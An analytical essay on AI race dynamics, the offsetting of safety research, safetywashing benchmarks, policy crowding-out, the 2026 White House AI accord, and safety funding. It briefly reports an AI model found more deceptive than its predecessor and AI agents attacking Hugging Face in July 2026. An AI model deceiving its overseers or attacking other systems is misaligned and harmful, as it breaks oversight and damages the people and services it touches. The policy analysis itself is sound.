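Gan's model of the takeoff period can be used to estimate how much of the benefit from better safety research would be lost because developers take more risk. In the racing version, three companies develop AI separately, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys all three. If they survive, half of the industry's value goes to the company that wins commercial leadership, and all three share the other half equally. A company that finishes a year before its two rivals, which finish together, has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three finish at the same time.

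Suppose one company considers finishing a month earlier. It would get its money sooner, which is worth 0.25%. Its chance of winning would also rise from 33.3% to about 35%, which would increase the value it expects by 2.5%. The total gain would be 2.75%.

But if all three companies finished a month earlier, the total hazard would rise by some amount V. Each company adds only a third of V, and it ignores the losses of its rivals, which a catastrophe would also destroy. So a company speeds up as long as V/3 is less than 2.75%, or V is less than 8.25%. Each further month saved adds more hazard than the last, so all three stop speeding up when V reaches 8.25%.

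Under a common limit on speed, the three companies would speed up or slow down together. If all three finish a month earlier, none improves its chance of winning, so each gains only 0.25%, and each faces the whole of V. A limit chosen to maximise their combined value would therefore stop them when V reached 0.25%, a level 33 times lower.

Without a limit, the companies race at full speed, as in Gan's basic model, and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the common limit, they use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, take 69 months instead of 18, and have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the limit could delay them by no more than a year, the chance would be 47%.

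Gan separates two causes of the race, the prize for leadership and each company's neglect of the harm to its rivals. If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed didn't matter, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If the companies still competed for the prize but each counted the full hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%. The prize therefore explains 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit if we remove it first, but only 39% if we remove the neglect first. The causes reinforce each other because a company that counts only a third of the hazard gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

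The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These percentages are weak evidence about actual companies, because Gan chose the value of a head start so that companies in the model would spend half their computing power on capability research.

Now suppose that safety research becomes more productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if speed doesn't change | Capability research when companies race (share of computing power) | Risk when companies race | Risk with a common limit |
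|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

If safety research became a quarter more productive and the companies didn't react, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But another month of delay would then reduce the risk by less, so the companies would have less reason to wait. They would speed up, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the three improvements in the table, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

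Better research lowers the risk in every row, which is far from Peltzman's complete offset. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from this model that safety research is useless or harmful. But a common limit lowers the risk much more, by 69 percentage points without any improvement in research, compared with 31 points from doubling the productivity of research without a limit.

Research and the limit are substitutes in effect here, because doubling the productivity of research lowers risk by only about two percentage points once there is a limit. However, it removes about 40% of the remaining risk with or without the limit.

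Better safety research can even slow the race, because it gives companies that had abandoned safety a reason to think that waiting would help. If safety research were a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, delay would help so little that the companies would devote 95% of their computing power to capability research, and the risk would be 89%. Raising productivity to the level Gan assumes would lower the risk by 14 points, compared with 11 if the companies kept the same speed.

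Companies would also offset a requirement to spend more on safety. If each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, all three would move computing power from serving customers to capability research. The risk would fall to 54%, or to 4% if the requirement came with a common limit on speed. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue.

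One careful company can't do much about this alone. If it slowed to the pace of the common limit, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would be 57%. In theory, complete openness would work as well as a limit, because if every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would increase the danger equally for all of them. In practice, companies publish late and keep some discoveries to themselves, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

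All these results depend on fear of a catastrophe holding companies back. A company that ignores the danger is already going as fast as its chips and money allow, so reducing the danger won't speed it up. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that reckless companies may reject even convincing safety research for financial reasons. If so, only the careful companies will speed up. Their extra speed offsets some of the benefit of the research, but it also makes the reckless companies less likely to pull ahead.

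### Other models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described an AI race in which each team gives up some of its ability to compete for the sake of safety. The team with the most ability left wins, and the winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster. When the teams know each other's abilities, the winner's safety is:

safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

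The lead is the difference in ability between the best two teams. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 20% if enmity is 1 and 40% if enmity is 0.5. If the leader were any safer, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and win.

If a breakthrough halves the ability a team must give up for each unit of safety, then by the same reasoning the leader can be twice as safe without losing, going from 20% to 40%. The leader doesn't offset this gain by taking more risk, because it uses its whole lead for safety both before and after the breakthrough. Gan's companies respond differently because they can always improve their chance of winning by going a little faster. *Racing to the precipice* also shows that danger can increase with more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly,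 better information about the other teams.

In a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are:

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

X is the computing power a developer uses for safety, p is the developer's performance, and A is the productivity of its safety work. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance, respectively, improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

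Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety fall to about 2.8 to 1. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 4.8 to 1. Cheaper computing power therefore makes the race more dangerous when θ is 2 and safer when θ is 0.5. Gan's model leaves out the choice of how to split computing power between safety and performance, because it fixes the share that goes to safety.

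A better safety method raises A, and the equations of Jensen and colleagues imply that this can either raise or lower spending on safety. If two identical developers each risk causing a disaster, each spends most on safety when it has a two-in-three chance of avoiding one. A better method leads them to spend more when the chance is below that level, because success becomes realistic, and less when it is above, because less danger remains. This resembles Gan's model, where better research first slows companies down and then speeds them up.

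In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can also be wrong about A. Those that think safety is easier than it is will spend too little on it. An imagined breakthrough can therefore be worse than no breakthrough, because developers take more risk without gaining any protection.

### An experiment with people

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338.

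Participants played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything from the game. The chance of a setback was the proportion of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

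Comparing the maximum risks is the closest thing here to a test of offsetting. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups, but players in both chose unsafe development 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference. People who liked risky gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

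These figures suggest very little offsetting. A winner who made unsafe choices at the average rate would face a risk of about 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If the 10% group had behaved like the 60% group, its risk would have been 5.6%, so riskier choices offset only about 3% of the benefit. Even this may be an overestimate, because the 10% group took part later and contained many more South Africans. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for such characteristics.

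Players responded more to each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose it half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, being a step further behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Players who had just chosen unsafe development were instead slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns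 as causal.

It is also much easier to gamble with £2 than with a company. More importantly, a setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment left out the shared danger that makes racing so harmful in Gan's model. Repeating the experiment with a disaster that takes both players' money would be useful.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can also speed up AI development even if no company decides to take more risk. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

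In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to specify in code. They hoped it would help people give AI systems the right goals. It also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of one with more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, which helped start the present commercial race.

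Christiano has argued that the research was still worth doing. The method is fairly simple, so he thinks companies would soon have used something like it anyway. He also thinks avoiding it would have hidden how capable the models already were, and made progress more abrupt when somebody did make them useful. Nobody can rerun the past few years without the method, so it is hard to say how much it accelerated AI.

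Some acceleration can be worth accepting. At full speed in Gan's model, finishing a month earlier adds about 6% to the total hazard. So a method that removed 10% of the hazard but brought the end forward by a month would still make the world safer, while one that removed 3% would not. (This assumes that companies don't also decide to race harder.)

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that capability research can increase a developer's "safety budget". A developer with a very useful system may be willing to give up some of its usefulness to make it safer, much as people buy safer cars when they get richer. This assumes a reasonable developer, and Redwood Research says the model describes some situations well and others poorly. In a close race, the developer might instead use the improvement to get ahead.

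### Mistaking capability for safety

If people can't tell safety research from capability research, companies can present progress in capability as safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how often this confusion affects safety benchmarks. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. In the table below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

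| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
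| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 68% with each other. By that standard, the first three benchmarks are hardly distinct from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied have this problem. The negative figures are also worrying, because they mean more capable models tended to do worse.

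The correlation between a model's calibration and its accuracy can depend heavily on how calibration is measured. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 96% correlation with accuracy because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, which isolates the error in the model's confidence, had a correlation of only 20%.

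A benchmark can be relevant to safety even when the correlation is high. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians better is both more capable and less likely to hit them. Ren and colleagues argue that companies will make this kind of progress anyway, so researchers who want to reduce risk should work on problems that will remain as models improve. This is good advice for dividing a research budget, but it could lead funders to reject a useful method just because it also makes models more capable.

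Comparing different models also can't show what a particular method does. A new training technique might make a model more honest without making it more capable, even if more capable models generally score higher on honesty. Testing the same model with and without the technique would show this. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could run such tests, but doubt that the practice would last once companies began to compete on a benchmark.

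The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may well have changed. But there is newer evidence that more capable models don't automatically behave better. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more deceptive than its predecessor. A company that judged its progress by the first three benchmarks in the table could have missed this, and might have sped up because it thought its models were getting safer.

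## Does support for one measure reduce support for the others?

Critics use the word "distraction" for two different problems. One is that attention to one danger could reduce attention to another. For example, people who read that AI might kill everyone could stop worrying about biased hiring software. The other is that a mild measure could reduce demand for a stronger one against the same danger. For example, people who read that AI companies have promised to audit themselves could stop asking for a law.

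So far, experiments give little support to the complaint about attention and quite a lot to the complaint about mild measures, but nearly all the evidence on mild measures comes from climate and environmental policy.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

If people had a fixed amount of concern about AI, campaigning for a treaty to prevent extinction would reduce support for ordinary laws on fraud and discrimination.

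Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

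People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not rate it as less capable of causing immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the February experiment they rated it as slightly more capable of causing them, though the June experiment gave only weak evidence of this. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

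One result points the other way. In the May experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the larger June experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, and could easily be chance.

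*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, overstates what these experiments show when it concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Participants read five headlines in one sitting, while newspaper readers may see such headlines for years. More importantly, a person can be very worried about both dangers at once, but a committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days between them.

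*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It takes the experiments as evidence that warnings of extinction don't distract individuals, but leaves open how such warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

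Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI seem impressive, which attracts investment and distracts from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper finds it more plausible that technology executives could distract people from present harms by resisting regulation and recommending self-regulation instead. But then the offer of self-regulation would be the distraction, and it could work just as well if the executives never mentioned extinction.

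### When a mild measure looks like enough

Six experiments published in 2019 examined whether a mild climate policy reduces support for a strong one, a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild policy was a nudge, which steers people's choices without forcing them. Electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable energy unless they opted out. Participants imagined that they were policymakers. Some could choose only between the tax and nothing, while others could also choose the nudge, alone or with the tax.

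Later experiments varied the order instead, so some participants decided on the nudge before considering the tax. The experiments also covered pensions, using a nudge into workplace saving and an expansion of Social Security, the American state pension.

| Strong measure | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeated with more people | 72% | 63% |
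| Carbon tax, with its costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| The same, in a new experiment | 45% | 26% |
| The same, but with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, varying the order | 61% | 43% |
| Social Security, varying the order | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Social Security, graduates of a public policy school | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, varying the order again | 70% | 60% |

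Support fell in nine of the ten comparisons. Four of the drops were not statistically significant by themselves, but most groups had only about 200 people. With groups of that size, an experiment would miss a real drop of nine points about half the time.

The exception was the pension nudge, which did not reduce support for the carbon tax. Participants gave up on the tax only when the nudge seemed to deal with the same problem, so they weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Expertise made little difference. Support for the strong measures also fell among the public policy graduates, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that involved public policy.

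Participants generally thought the nudge would reduce pollution about as much as the tax, although the tax would do far more. In the last experiment, some participants learned how little the nudge would achieve before they considered the tax. Their support for the tax was 72%, compared with 60% among people who considered the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge was about 80% in both groups. It may therefore be possible to adopt a mild measure without losing support for a strong one, as long as somebody explains how little the mild one does.

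Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. If AI policy works the same way, voluntary promises could reduce support for binding laws, but the reverse is unlikely.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how companies' voluntary promises affect support for strict rules in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants said how much they supported rules such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then read about voluntary efforts by companies and answered again. In some versions companies promised containers with 70% recycled content, in others only 30%, and either the whole industry or half of it took part. Fairly modest programmes reduced demand for strict rules in all three groups, even the activists, and the effect was strongest when every company joined.

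In a short article about this work, Malhotra (2019) reports simulations of the political outcome. Without self-regulation, the side that wants strict rules dominates in 68% of cases. This falls to 4% if the whole industry makes the stronger promise and to 16% if it makes the weaker one. So the companies could promise less than half as much recycled material and still get about four fifths of the political benefit. These figures are simulation results, not the share of people who changed their minds, but they suggest that people pay more attention to how many companies sign up than to what they promise.

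It can be reasonable to want a law less after companies have acted. If every company kept a promise to use 70% recycled material, a ban on plastic packaging would achieve less, so the promise and the ban would be substitutes. Crowding out does harm when support for a law falls further than the law's usefulness, which is much more likely when a whole industry makes a weak promise.

The effect may also be temporary, because a voluntary promise might delay a law only until the problem gets visibly worse. One of Malhotra's examples is Juul, an e-cigarette company that stopped selling sweet and fruity flavours in shops to try to prevent stricter rules. Vaping among American teenagers continued to rise, and in January 2020 the Food and Drug Administration moved against most flavoured cartridges anyway.

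### The promise of a technical fix

News of progress in technical safety research might reduce support for treaties and laws in the same way as a voluntary promise. The best-studied parallel is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with tiny particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the gases that cause warming, and critics have long feared that even research on it would give people an excuse to keep polluting.

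*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which German participants each received €10 to spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and participants kept whatever they didn't spend. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about geoengineering, including its risks. Another read extra material about future warming, to test whether any difference came simply from reading more.

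People who read only the basic text bought 4.0 offsets on average. Those who read the extra material on warming bought 4.2, and those who read about geoengineering bought 4.6. These differences were not statistically significant. When Merk and colleagues controlled for factors such as education and a sense of moral obligation, the geoengineering group bought about 0.8 more offsets than the basic group, a statistically significant difference.

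The increase is less certain than it looks. Merk and colleagues measured some of the controls after participants read the texts, so the texts could have influenced the answers. If reading about geoengineering makes people feel more obliged to cut emissions, then comparing people who feel equally obliged no longer compares two random groups fairly. The analysis also left out almost half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly because they took less than 12 minutes. It is safer to conclude that people did not buy fewer offsets. Even the uncontrolled averages are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.15 offsets.

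Larger studies have mostly found no effect in either direction. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested 2,284 Americans with real money at stake and found that information about geoengineering did not significantly change what they did or which policies they preferred. A survey of about 2,500 Americans the same year covered eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and an international treaty, and found no significant effect on overall support. An experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users also found little effect, except when the messages or the people delivering them were extreme.

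Exaggerated claims about one measure can reduce support for others. In one experiment, support for cutting emissions fell among participants who read a description of geoengineering so optimistic that they might have thought there was little else to do about climate change. A more moderate description had no such effect. Another study found that people who had to make policy decisions expected others to become complacent, but it found no evidence that this happened. Legislators might likewise overestimate how easily news of technical progress would reassure the public.

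The results of the nudge and geoengineering experiments seem to conflict, perhaps because the two measures sound very different. Participants could adopt the nudge at once, and they thought it would be effective and nearly painless. Geoengineering sounded risky and uncertain. In the survey of 2,500 Americans, people who read only about geoengineering became more concerned about global warming, perhaps because they thought scientists would consider it only if the problem was very serious. A partial solution seems to reduce support for a full one mainly when it sounds painless, safe and ready to use.

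News about alignment research could therefore increase or reduce support for restraint. A headline about scientists trying to stop AI from deceiving them may well alarm people and increase support. A company's announcement that it had nearly solved alignment would be much closer to the optimistic description of geoengineering.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI companies' voluntary commitments change what people want from governments. Malhotra and colleagues' study is probably the best guide, but people are less familiar with AI catastrophes than with plastic packaging, and they may trust AI companies more or less than food companies. Voters also know little about what makes a good AI safety measure, so they could rely even more on how many companies have signed a commitment.

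### The fight over state laws

A weak law can also replace a strong one without changing anyone's opinion. In the United States, Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. The White House and the AI industry argue that companies can't cope with different rules in every state. Whether pre-emption weakens regulation depends on what the federal law contains.

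In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*. That December, Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from making their own rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). By then several states, including California, Colorado, Texas and Utah, had AI laws that covered private companies. Texas bans the development of AI that encourages suicide or crime.

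The White House's other aims for the federal law included protecting children, limiting the effect of AI on electricity prices, respecting intellectual property and preventing censorship. These are real problems, but they don't include the loss of control over advanced AI. A federal law that addressed only these problems and overrode state AI laws could remove a state's rules on the most dangerous models without replacing them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that the plan lacked strong accountability for AI companies.

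The plan looked like a political bargain. Neil Chilson, a Republican who advises on AI policy, told AP that it covered the main issues that might stop a bill and seemed designed to attract wider support. A legislator who cares most about children's use of chatbots might accept pre-emption in return for rules on such use. Unlike the participants in the nudge experiments, this legislator does not have to believe that the weaker measure solves the other problems.

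In June, members of both parties in the House proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years instead of ten (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The proposal would also write some existing federal programmes into law. A shorter override does less damage if Congress fails to produce good rules, but three years is a long time in AI development.

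### After the summer's incidents

All this began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In the following months, several prominent people and companies asked for more than one kind of measure. The July open letter asked for tools to pace AI development. In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules and published its guidelines on training. Representative Yassamin Ansari went further than the companies by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

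Anthropic's Dario Amodei combined several of these ideas in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

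Among these few company leaders and politicians, support for one measure did not obviously reduce support for the others. A serious incident gives people a reason to want better research, stricter laws and international cooperation together. But their views don't show what happened to public opinion, and the companies were asking for rules they would help to write.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note from an American law firm, Trump ordered a voluntary system in June that let the US government examine frontier models before their release. In September, amid growing calls for regulation, he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing". He also continued to reject international regulation, although his government held its dialogue with China that month.

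On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
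- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

They also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices.

These would be useful steps if the companies carried them out well. Managers would find it harder to hide information from a board that regularly hears from outside auditors. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is a single page, is not legally binding and does not limit what the companies may build.

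Almost every leading American developer signed the accord, and such wide participation was the feature that mattered most in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. If it does, some people may also see less need for a law. Whether they would be right depends on details that most of them will never see, such as how much access the auditors get and what happens if a company ignores the auditors.

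### Did the accord replace a law?

The signatories of the White House AI accord wrote that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). If companies get used to external audits, a later law requiring them will cost less and meet less resistance. The companies could also discover which kinds of audit work before Congress has to choose one.

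Voluntary promises by AI companies have sometimes come before binding rules and probably made the rules easier to write. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would take steps including testing their models before release. That October, Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans, which several companies were already doing voluntarily.

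However, Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress had not turned the promises of 2023 into a general law on AI safety. His administration has also presented cooperation with companies as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. People in the nudge experiments supported the carbon tax more when they knew how little the nudge would do, but a government that presents an accord as better than regulation is unlikely to emphasize the accord's limits.

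On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. Crowell & Moring expects the force to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. Companies still asked for common rules after the accord, as OpenAI did in its proposal of 30 November. States also kept their own laws, including the new ones on audits. But Congress is not known to have passed a frontier AI safety law by early December.

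It is therefore too early to say that the accord came before legislation, and the lack of a law does not show that the accord replaced one. Congress had not passed such a law before the accord either. Trump opposed strict rules before and after he signed the accord, a bill would probably have needed votes from both parties in the Senate, and they disagreed about pre-emption. Any of these could explain the lack of a law even if the accord changed no one's opinion.

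The events after Amodei's essay are just as hard to interpret. Companies quickly accepted outside evaluators, the easiest of his three proposals, and 17 days later the accord included external audits. The harder proposals, on industry coordination and global cooperation, made much less progress. But a company can hire an auditor in a few weeks, while an international agreement takes years, so events would have looked much the same whether or not the audits reduced the pressure for the other two proposals.

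Opinion polls taken before and after the accord wouldn't show whether it reduced support for a binding law either. Suppose 50% of people wanted such a law in June, the summer's incidents raised this to 70% by September, and the accord then lowered it to 62% by December. Someone who compared June with December would see a 12-point rise and might conclude that the accord had done no harm. Comparing September with December would reveal the eight-point fall, but people forgetting the incidents could be enough to explain it.

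An experiment could separate these explanations fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the accord, a version that only half the companies had signed, or the accord and its limits, with a fourth group reading nothing. They could then ask everyone how much they support a licensing law, a treaty and public funding for safety research. With about 450 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point fall like the one in the repeated carbon tax experiment. The researchers could also question the same people again after the next serious incident to see whether any complacency had lasted.

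## Are there enough people, money and time for all three?

Even people who support all three instruments have to decide where to send their money and what to work on. If the budget is fixed, as in the earlier example of dividing effort between research and governance, spending more on one leaves less for the other. But philanthropic spending on AI safety has roughly tripled in a year, while the number of people who know how to use the money has grown much more slowly.

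### The money

Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (mostly recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

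Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grantmaking platform keeps up to date, lists 13 funders as of 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
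| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Manifund describes many of these numbers as best guesses from public information. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and some grants are missing because nobody has announced them. A few of the 2026 figures are little more than intentions. Longview's comes from hiring materials it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's is an upper limit for everything it funds, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, still hasn't published the list of grants it said it was finalising in June. The table also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work, which could well be larger.

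None of these totals separates technical research from governance, and the same funders often pay for both. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, offered money for policy, law and international coordination as well as technical work on governance. Much of the money comes from the same people. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are Coefficient Giving's main donors, and Moskovitz is providing about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. If Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds about treaties, it would matter more than if most of the other funders combined did.

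### The people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. These figures roughly match the total staff at the organisations it lists, grouped by employer. A similar count in 2022 found 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

| Employer | Technical | Non-technical |
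|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | 90 | 20 |
| Government bodies | 50 | 85 |
| Universities | 135 | 55 |
| Non-profits and smaller companies | 330 | 330 |

The author looked at each organisation's website, LinkedIn pages and publications, and then made a self-described intuitive guess. Readers thought the guesses were low. The list gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff, but one reader put the true number above 40. Another pointed out that the new count had also raised the estimates for earlier years, and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. The method also misses people who work on safety only some of the time, and the big companies may have many of them.

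Such a count can easily go wrong, as it did for MIRI. The lists record its technical research as having ended in 2024 and give it five people in advocacy. But MIRI (2025) reported in December that it had about seven staff in communications alone, plus a governance team and a small amount of alignment research.

More importantly, the count includes almost nobody who would negotiate a treaty or enforce a law. It includes 50 people at the EU's AI Office but nobody from foreign ministries, legislatures or courts. It covers only specialists in AI safety, and non-specialists will do most of the work of governing AI.

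Even if the field now has twice as many people as the 2025 count found, the grants expected for 2026 would come to about $840,000 per person. Some of that money pays for computing power or covers several years, but companies and governments also pay many of these people. It therefore seems unlikely that a general shortage of money is forcing anyone to choose between research and governance.

### What they actually compete for

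*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, argues that the shortage is of people who can find and check good projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

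A commenter who had made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund said he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why they shouldn't simply be sent the money. The reply was that some organisations want to depend less on one funder, that others are waiting for a review, and that most of the new staff's time would go into finding gaps and recruiting people to fill them. This takes much longer than answering applications. The objection seems fair for established research groups, which can hire more people or buy more computing power. It applies less to verification technology, which the post lists among the gaps, because somebody often has to create the organisation before anyone can fund it.

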